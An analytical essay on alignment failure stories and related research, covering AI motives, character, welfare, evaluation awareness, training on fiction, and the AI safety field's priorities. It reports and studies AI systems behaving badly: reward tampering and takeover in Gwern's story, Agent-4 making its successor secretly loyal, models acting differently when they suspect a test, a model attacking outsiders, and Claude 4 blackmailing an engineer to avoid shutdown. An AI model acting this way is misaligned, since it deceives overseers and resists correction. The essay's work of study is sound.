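The best-known stories describe how AI systems reason and what they want in some detail, but cover their character less and almost never address whether they can suffer. An AI's reasoning and motives explain why it takes a particular step. Its character is how it tends to behave across many situations, such as whether it stays honest when lying would be easier. Its experience, if it has any, is what it feels like to be that system, and its welfare is how well things go for it. A chess program has something like a motive, because it picks moves that win, but hardly anyone thinks it has a character or feels anything.

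### How the machines think

In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern follows an AI's thinking almost hour by hour. An experimental program called HQU trains on a huge range of tasks until it acquires the concept of being an agent in a world. "HQU now has an I," Gwern writes. HQU works out that its reward comes from software, much like other software it has learned to manipulate. It knows its makers would call tampering with the reward cheating, but it doesn't care.

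HQU then reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, which behaves well at first and later pursues a goal such as making paperclips. Clippy's situation matches its own, so HQU assigns a 0.001 per cent probability to being Clippy. The reward Clippy could give itself by taking over the world is so large that even this small probability makes HQU start to favour what Clippy would do, such as learning to hack. HQU treats this behaviour as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability reaches 0.1 per cent and rises by one unit of log odds an hour, which would take it past 50 per cent in about seven hours if Gwern means natural logarithms. HQU soon breaks into a badly written website, and after that it has little doubt that it is Clippy.

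Gwern spells out the reasoning, so readers can object to a particular step. They might doubt, for example, that a program would treat fiction as evidence about itself. Gwern answers that people often write fiction about real things, so a program that is good at predicting text will learn about the world from fiction.

*AI 2027* explains its AIs' motives by how each model was trained. Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and pushing AI research forward, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint, the way a chief executive might treat regulations. When it designs its successor, Agent-5, it has its own alignment problem, because it has to make Agent-5 want what Agent-4 wants. In the "race" ending, after everyone is dead, the AI keeps bioengineered human-like creatures that read progress reports all day and excitedly approve of them, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

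Most of the other stories describe their machines' motives in much less detail. The machines in Christiano's 2021 story act to prevent bad reports, and readers learn almost nothing else about them.

### A character that nobody designed

*What 2026 looks like* gives the most detailed account of how an AI might acquire a character. In the story, people ask chatbots about their feelings millions of times a day. Training rewards the answers users enjoy and discourages embarrassing inconsistencies, so each chatbot settles on one description of itself. If an answer offends some group, people share screenshots, and the company retrains the chatbot until it says something safer.

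The chatbots end up saying that some things are painful for them, that the system is rigged, and that they want humans and AI to live together in a "fully automated luxury space utopia". Chatbots trained in other online political communities have different opinions, and nobody chose any of these personalities.

In October 2023, Kokotajlo revised this forecast. Users did want less restricted chatbots, but a few large companies controlled the best models and faced too little competition to have to provide them. Companies have since tried to design their models' characters. Anthropic, for example, has written a "constitution" describing how its model Claude should think and behave.

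### Feelings, real or reported

Some companies in Kokotajlo's story try to stop their chatbots from claiming feelings. Users get around this by asking about "anticipation of negative reward" instead of pain, or by asking what the chatbot would feel if it had feelings. The companies compromise by having the chatbot warn that the subject is controversial and link to scientific discussion before it talks about its feelings.

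Kokotajlo never says whether the chatbots feel anything. He ends by asking whether they are honest, deceive themselves, lie knowingly or have no feelings to report. If anyone in his imagined 2026 knows the answer, they can't convince anyone else, and the real debate is in roughly the same state.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom counted harm to digital minds among the ways advanced AI could go terribly wrong, and called it "mind crime". An AI that wanted to understand human psychology might simulate people in so much detail that the simulations were conscious, run vast numbers of them, and delete them once it had learned enough. An AI might also threaten to torture simulated people as blackmail.

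People would notice most of the catastrophes in Bostrom's book because they would be the victims. Mind crime happens inside a computer, so people could live comfortably beside an enormous atrocity and think that everything had gone well. An alignment failure story that ends when humans are safe can't show this outcome.

### Why writers held back

Few of the writers explain why they left out experience, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. One reason was probably a fear of humanising machines. Someone who imagines an angry robot may conclude that a system without anger is harmless, but alignment researchers were trying to explain that an AI could take over in pursuit of almost any goal, whether or not it feels anything. Gwern jokes about humanising machines by writing that Clippy "simulates that it would internally smile in satisfaction".

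The writers also wanted to avoid film clichés. Christiano, for example, began *What failure looks like* by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious machine. Believing that an AI was conscious was also somewhat embarrassing. In Kokotajlo's story, people in 2024 joke about the "naive basement-dweller" whose only friend is a chatbot and who thinks it is conscious.

Film-makers, by contrast, overused the theme of AI personhood. *Stories for the Future 2024* (Levent, 2025) describes a day-and-a-half workshop to which Stanford University invited 11 science fiction film-makers and AI researchers. Pairs turned research papers into scenes that had to include an AI but could not be about AI personhood or AI as a threat, evidently because the organisers thought both themes were overused. This is evidence about screenwriting, though, and alignment researchers who avoided AI personhood because films had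 overused it could easily neglect a real question.

### When a model thinks it is in a test

Readers of fiction can usually trust the narrator about what an AI wants, but researchers have to infer a real model's goals from its behavior, its written reasoning, and what they can detect inside it. This is hardest when the model identifies the situation as a possible test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Many failure stories depend on it, because an AI that plans to behave well only until it is strong enough has to know when people are checking. Oversight is getting harder in other ways too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

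A model can suspect it is being tested without having bad intentions. The important question is whether the suspicion changes what the model does, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic doesn't answer it. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found awareness of a test connected to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, another recent model. But according to cheema, Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

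*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line hardly changed the earlier Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and used one kind of task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

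One possible explanation for the drop is that the model is hiding a willingness to cheat, which would be close to the plot of a takeover story. Another is that it read the extra line as a hint that the user cared about the rules, in which case a clearer instruction could have the same effect in ordinary work. Both explanations predict the same fall from 34 to 7 per cent, and asking the model may not settle which is right. After Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders during a British test in July 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people.

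The famous stories correctly predicted that models would recognise tests. But their AI systems usually have a settled goal and know what they are doing, whereas the evidence from 2026 also fits models whose reasons are muddled or change with the situation. A story about such a model would be harder to write, and its human characters would find it much harder to decide what to do.

### Could an AI be a victim?

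Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future. Robust agency means, roughly, pursuing goals through something like beliefs, desires and reflection. Some philosophers think this is enough for a system to matter morally, even if it has no feelings. Long and Sebo's team didn't claim that any existing system was conscious or robustly agentic, but they asked companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

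In Asterisk's *Are AIs People?*, Long gave a probability, when pressed, of 5 per cent for the time of the interview and 40 per cent for 2030. Even 5 per cent could matter a lot because companies run many copies of a model. If a company runs a million copies of a system that has a 5 per cent chance of being able to suffer, the expected number of copies that can suffer is 50,000. But the copies are nearly identical, so the real number is probably either zero or a million.

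MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, include "digital beings worthy of moral consideration" among the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring. They argue that people can't always leave such challenges to future AI systems. This seems especially true of AI welfare, since an AI advising on it might have a stake in the answer.

Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, and that August it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. By November 2026 such work had become fairly routine. The blog review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's welfare assessment of its new model contained few surprises, and discussed the assessment last.

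A model's welfare is hard to assess by asking how it feels, because training shapes the answer. Kokotajlo imagined training that rewards chatbots for claiming feelings. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, warns about training that makes them deny having any. It suggests that a model which learns to misreport its preferences might become less honest about itself in general. Its main comparison is with an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of unrelated questions. The comparison is suggestive, but a denial is a misreport only if the model has preferences, which nobody has established.

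Some critics think companies should avoid the subject of AI's inner life, or at least keep it out of the law. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that developers shouldn't build AI that seems conscious, because people would become attached to it and campaign for its rights whether or not it felt anything. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News).

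The Pope's objection is strongest against legal personhood. If a hospital's AI were legally a person, the hospital might try to blame it for a patient's death. The objection is much weaker against welfare research, since we can forbid cruelty to dogs without letting owners blame their dogs for harm the owners caused.

AI welfare also complicates the usual takeover plot. If an AI says it is terrified of being shut down, people have to decide whether to believe it. They may leave a dangerous system running if they believe a lie, or hurt something that can suffer if they ignore the truth. Stories that settle in advance whether the AI has feelings, or never mention them, leave out this decision.

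### Do stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

The program in Gwern's story turns hostile partly because it reads about a hostile AI. Researchers call the real-life version self-fulfilling misalignment. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. If much of that text about AI describes machines deceiving their makers, the model may predict that an AI assistant would do the same, especially in situations that the later training didn't cover.

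Models are trained on fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites an analysis finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. That figure doesn't show how many of them featured robots, or whether the robots had any effect on the model.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained small models on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. For other models, they supplemented the ordinary text with computer-generated documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems were tempted to misbehave and either did so or refused.

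Tice and colleagues then gave the models thousands of questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, based on the *AI 2027* scene in which Agent-4 designs its successor, the model had to choose whether to make its own successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to itself.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers before assistant training | Misaligned answers after assistant training |
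|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Very little, because of the filter | 31% | 28% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI, only in the last tenth or so | 67% | 42% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI, throughout | 9% | 9% |

The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is weak evidence, because random guessing would score 50. On a separate set of questions, for which the team had written no matching documents, the rate stayed at 40 per cent. When models read the documents late in training, the effect was much clearer and also appeared on the separate questions.

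The results after assistant training fit the hypothesis least well. The model trained throughout on text about misaligned AI gave fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, removing failure stories from the training text could do some harm. Filtering still helped a little, but adding examples of good behaviour helped far more.

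These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the team had the budget to train each version only once. Anthropic has studied larger models that act on their own. In its tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail to a gap in safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

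Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. Anthropic was blunter in public, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). But Anthropic didn't train a model without science fiction to see whether the blackmail stopped.

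The team did test a remedy. Documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In one set of experiments, the team added about 12,000 stories that describe an AI's inner state while it sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. These reduced bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team isn't sure whether the psychological detail was necessary or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

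A remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on chats in which it advised users about the users' own ethical dilemmas. These chats included no stories about AI, yet training on them cut misbehaviour on three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Tice and colleagues found that old novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than documents that directly described AI making hard choices.

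Models can also pick up habits from human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9 per cent of the rude conversations.

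None of these experiments added or removed *AI 2027*, Gwern's story or any other famous story. Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens of documents about misaligned AI, which is about 27,000 times the length of the seven best-known stories, even if those total 150,000 words (about 200,000 tokens). The internet contains many copies and discussions of the stories, but probably not enough to make up the difference. A hundred stories were enough to change GPT-4.1, but they came at the end of its training, and the effect was much weaker in some tests that mixed the stories with large amounts of other text.

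*Story Imprinting* found that models picked up more habits from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive ones. In early tests, whether the characters were human or AI made no significant difference. An openly murderous robot might therefore influence models less than a polite, useful AI that secretly works against its users. Alignment researchers usually write about the second kind, but nobody has tested whether their stories have this effect.

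## Did the omissions skew the field's priorities?

Far more AI safety researchers have worked on misalignment than on most other dangers from AI. The gap is probably larger than the researchers' own beliefs justified for power grabs, and perhaps for some other dangers. But there is little evidence that alignment failure stories caused the gap, and work also grew on some dangers that the famous stories had barely touched.

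Uneven priorities in the field don't by themselves show that the stories did harm, though critics of the stories often draw that conclusion. A hospital with forty heart surgeons and two skin specialists has made a mistake only if its patients need a different mix. Even then, it would be unfair to blame a television drama about heart surgery if the hospital had hired most of the surgeons before the drama came out.

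### Who works on what

About 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. Control means containing AI systems that may not be aligned. For many other risks, 80,000 Hours puts the number in the tens.

These counts are rough, and they exaggerate the difference in how well protected we are. A health official who checks orders of synthetic DNA makes AI-assisted bioterrorism harder, but nobody would call them an AI safety researcher. Some alignment work, such as auditing models for hidden aims, also protects against people, and some of the engineers who train models to refuse dangerous requests may be among the 1,000.

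Power grabs probably get less of this uncounted help. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* says the organisation has ranked risks from AI first since 2016, but its article on them was mainly about AI whose goals conflict with people's. It has now added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. It isn't sure how likely or severe they would be, but considers work on them so neglected that someone choosing a career might do more good there than on AI takeover. It also says the problem might look less pressing once more people have studied it.

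80,000 Hours lists the moral status of digital minds and gradual disempowerment as "emerging" problems, which it considers more speculative for now.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue more broadly that getting ready for advanced AI involves much more than aligning it, because rapid progress could also bring other dangers, such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. If they are right, a field that works mostly on alignment is neglecting most of the dangers they list. But someone could agree that these dangers deserve attention and still think alignment should get the largest share.

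### What researchers believed in 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was responsible. Of those asked, 75 replied.

In one scenario, a single hostile system quickly takes over the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Two more came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, one from each part. The others were deliberate misuse and a war that became catastrophic because of AI.

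The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other" it was 20 per cent. Respondents' median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50 per cent. This is more than the sum of the three separate medians, because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians.

Respondents disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own answers. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more.

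Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discusses the survey and includes some results that the public summary left out. People in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical people worried more about failing to solve hard optimisation problems, a difference of roughly 15 per cent against 10. Alexander had expected war and misuse to rank higher overall, because people could kill everyone with AI before the stranger scenarios have time to happen, even if those scenarios are correct.

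Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noticed that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents considered it about as likely as the others. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, and most of those had never appeared in any public write-up. Researchers were therefore giving substantial probability to dangers that hardly anyone had written about. This is probably the best evidence that the published scenarios were a skewed sample of what researchers feared.

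Written scenarios may also change what researchers believe. Since their first year in the field, 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario. Nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years, and the survey team suggested that respondents might have shifted probability to them without finding the original scenario less plausible. But respondents had also seen several years of progress in machine learning, which could have changed their minds even without the new scenarios.

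### What the survey can't tell us

The survey assumed an existential catastrophe, so it didn't measure how much respondents cared about near-misses, ordinary failures or the welfare of AI systems. A respondent could have thought a faulty hospital system was the most urgent AI problem and still left it out of every answer.

The choice of scenarios also matters, because the survey team picked the five most prominent in earlier discussions and so was partly asking researchers to rate what the field already talked about. Three of the five were about misalignment. People often give a danger a higher total probability when a questionnaire splits it into parts, so misuse might have received a higher total if the survey had listed terrorism, coups and permanent surveillance states separately.

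The 75 respondents had also chosen to work on AI safety or governance, often at organisations that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had influenced. If stories and books had shaped their beliefs, the stories could still have skewed the field's priorities even if staffing matched those beliefs. The survey is six years old and the headcounts are much more recent, so comparing the two assumes that beliefs haven't changed much in between.

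### Is twenty to one too many?

Subject to those warnings, a rough calculation can show how much of the imbalance needs explaining. If each doubling of the number of people working on a danger removes the same fraction of it, the best way to divide a workforce is in proportion to the size of each danger. On the survey's medians, misalignment is about five times as likely as misuse to cause a catastrophe (50 per cent against 10), so the best division would put 200 people on misuse for every 1,000 on misalignment.

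If "in the tens" means 50 people worked on misuse, the ratio of misalignment staff to misuse staff would be 20 to 1. Someone could still defend that ratio by arguing that doubling the staff would remove four times as large a fraction of the danger from misalignment as of the danger from misuse.

The field's priorities are easier to defend on biological weapons and hacking, because far more than 50 people are already guarding against these threats. AI safety researchers might even be right to add nobody, if each extra person would make little difference among so many.

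That defence is much weaker for coups. Many judges, army officers and election officials protect democracies from being overthrown, but few of them are preparing for an army that can't refuse orders. The survey didn't ask about coups separately, so nobody can say exactly how many people should have been working on them, given its respondents' beliefs. A few dozen still seems low for a danger that 80,000 Hours now places near the top of its list.

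The calculation also shows why 80,000 Hours recommends neglected problems so strongly. Under the same assumption about doubling, the 51st person to work on a problem solves about twenty times as large a fraction of it as the 1,001st person to work on an equally tractable problem. Someone who thought a power grab was only a fifth as dangerous as an AI takeover might therefore still choose to work on power grabs.

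### Would the field have specialised anyway?

The famous failure stories may have kept researchers' attention on misalignment, but most appeared too late to have drawn it there. 80,000 Hours was already treating misalignment as the main danger from AI in 2016, two years after *Superintelligence*. Christiano published *What failure looks like* in 2019, and most of the other famous stories followed in 2021 or later.

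A critic could reply that Bostrom's book was itself full of vivid scenarios. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, an expert in the arts and humanities said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and Max Tegmark made superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this didn't make it the greatest risk. Fiction could plausibly skew a field this way, since a danger that makes a good story gets discussed at conferences, and students then choose it for their theses.

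In Tegmark's 2017 story, a group of people called the Omega Team uses its AI to take over the world. Power grabs did not become a popular research topic soon afterwards, which suggests that a good story isn't enough to attract researchers.

Skills probably explain more of the field's priorities than the omissions do. A graduate student in machine learning can train a small model to deceive its users and spend the next week trying to detect the deception. The student already knows how to do this work, an AI company will pay for it, and journal reviewers can judge whether it succeeded. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on a coup. Someone who wanted to prevent coups in 2020 would have needed to know about armies, constitutional law and AI, and would have struggled to define a successful project.

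Respondents worried most about the dangers closest to their own work. Training in machine learning may have made technical problems seem more likely to them, or people who already feared those problems may have chosen to train in machine learning. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and neither requires that failure stories influenced respondents' priorities.

The stories could also be a result of the field's priorities. An alignment researcher who spends the week thinking about how a model might deceive its trainers will naturally write stories about that at the weekend. The subjects of the stories would then match the field's staffing even if nobody had read them.

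Academic papers have some of the same gaps. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and complain that many treat AI as a rival mind, and that few consider infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. These papers appeared in academic journals, not the forums that published most of the stories, so people evidently neglect politics even when they aren't writing fiction. However, some of the academics may have read the stories.

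The review probably makes the neglect look worse than it was. It searched for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", then kept only papers that were mainly about existential risk. Papers about corporate power over AI may never use those terms. The search was also run in September 2024, before the 2025 papers on coups and gradual disempowerment.

### Where the work didn't follow the stories

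The amount of work on a danger did not always match how much the famous stories emphasised it, though it should have if stories set priorities. Misuse is the clearest example. It was absent from three of the six best-known stories published before 2025, but AI companies included it in their safety frameworks from the beginning.

These frameworks set thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises stronger precautions. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required them for a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. OpenAI's draft framework that December covered hacking, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that could act by themselves. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 also included biological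 and cyber threats.

Anthropic first moved a model to a stricter level of protection in May 2025. It said it could no longer rule out that the model, Claude Opus 4, would meaningfully help someone with basic technical knowledge who was trying to make a weapon.

Companies had practical reasons to start with weapons risks, whether or not a famous story had featured terrorists. Experts can write questions about growing a virus and check whether a model answers them, but it is much harder to test whether a model would act against its makers two years later. Governments were also asking about weapons, and no company wants its product to help a terrorist.

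The companies designed their frameworks mainly to stop customers, hackers and thieves from misusing a model. They wrote no comparable threshold for a model that could help their own chief executive take over a country. Alignment researchers' fiction probably didn't cause this omission, since a company has an obvious reason not to list its own leaders as a threat.

Work on coups grew mainly out of analysis. Forethought's 2025 report argues from the history of coups and contains only short scenarios. When 80,000 Hours explained why it had added power grabs to its list, it said that more issues had become apparent as AI advanced. It mentioned "secret loyalties", one of that report's central ideas, but no stories. Kastner's story about OpenBrain's chief executive came too late to have started the work.

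Fiction could still have affected the field's priorities. 80,000 Hours had previously listed "stable totalitarianism" as an emerging problem, so some people were already aware of the danger. They eventually studied it without a famous coup story to prompt them, but such a story in 2019 might have persuaded them to start sooner.

Gradual loss of control is an exception of the opposite kind, a risk that stories depicted but few researchers seem to have taken up. The first part of *What failure looks like* and Critch's production web, two of the most admired stories in the genre, are both about it. Despite years of publicity, 80,000 Hours still lists gradual disempowerment among its emerging problems. Researchers may have found the risk unconvincing, or they may have been convinced but unable to think of an experiment to run.

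Three examples can't settle the question, particularly when nobody chose them at random. A better test would be to ask grant-makers and researchers why they chose their topics, and compare their answers with what they had read at the time. Even that would miss some kinds of influence, because a story can affect a field without persuading anyone. For example, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett took two of their five survey scenarios directly from Christiano's essay, so even respondents who didn't like the essay had to use its categories.

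### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics often make the broader accusation that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British.

In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items as if for the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes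 were and how much they would matter.

In experiments, headlines about AI causing extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, participants who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes people more suspicious of it. Whichever headlines they read, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

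One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so three or four might have looked significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings were slightly higher, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

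The experiments are good evidence against a large and reliable distraction effect, but a small one could still exist, so the paper's title is a little too strong.

They also tested only one way in which distraction could happen. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for a hearing has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget or a researcher with three years of funding. Critics of the field's priorities mostly object to choices like these, and ratings from members of the public provide little evidence about them.

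### What makes people act

The evidence is less favourable to extinction warnings on a separate question, whether they persuade people to act. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the group measured how willing they were to act.

| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
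|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The table gives index scores, not percentages of people, for some of the harms in the trial. Extinction ranked last among all the harms, including those not shown. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as intentions.

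Polls show that most people are concerned about AI and want more regulation, but few join campaigns or demonstrate. Social Change Lab calls this a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports another test, with 1,063 people, in which extinction was also the weakest theme, coming last in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and don't relate a story of extinction to their own lives. The two tests differ somewhat on jobs, which ranked only in the middle of the British index.

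Campaigners' experience looks similar. PauseAI, which campaigns about extinction, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project ended. The comparison isn't quite fair to PauseAI, because signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest.

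Warnings about extinction may work better on politicians than on people taking online surveys. A three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used warnings about catastrophe to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to support AI safety measures publicly. Unlike survey respondents, a politician who has an hour with an expert can ask questions about the argument.

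This matters for alignment failure stories because most of them end in extinction or a permanent loss of control. A writer who wants to start a mass movement should probably write about a danger closer to readers' own lives. But most of the writers were trying to work out what might happen, and a danger can be real even if writing about it recruits few people. The tests also used short messages. A long story about characters the reader has come to know could make extinction feel less remote, or it could put readers off.

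### From the page to the government

Some scholars think these ideas have already limited what governments consider. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares three texts, each representing a different camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, warns that superintelligence will probably wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen, in his "techno-optimist" manifesto, wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms, wants the communities that AI affects to decide what gets built and to be able to refuse it.

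Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat the future as almost fixed unless people adopt the camp's own solution. They see similar thinking in government policy. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, based extra reporting requirements on how much computing power was used to train a model. They interpret this as assuming that more computing means more danger. That may be right, but officials could also have chosen computing power because it is easy to measure.

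They acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that researchers interview the people involved. One of their examples, Britain's AI Security Institute, fits poorly with the idea that talk of extinction narrows policy, because it studies misuse, bias and society's ability to cope with AI as well as loss of control and deceptive models.

Bareis and colleagues have more direct evidence that warnings of extinction reached people in power. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament, quoting a statement the Center for AI Safety had published that May. The statement is a single sentence with no plot, which shows that a warning can reach policymakers without a story.

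Some of their other examples are weaker. They say Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped make existential risk central to American policy. But Andreessen's manifesto attacks people who worry about such risks, so his influence would more likely have had the opposite effect.

*AI 2027* is the best candidate for a story that reached a government directly. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked about slowing AI down, he worried that China might keep going if America paused. The scenario was meant to show how a race with China could end in disaster, but a politician can read the same plot as a reason to win the race.

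*AI 2027* deserves neither credit nor blame for *Winning the Race*, the AI plan the administration published in July 2025. President Trump had signed his order on removing barriers to American AI in January, more than two months before the scenario came out.
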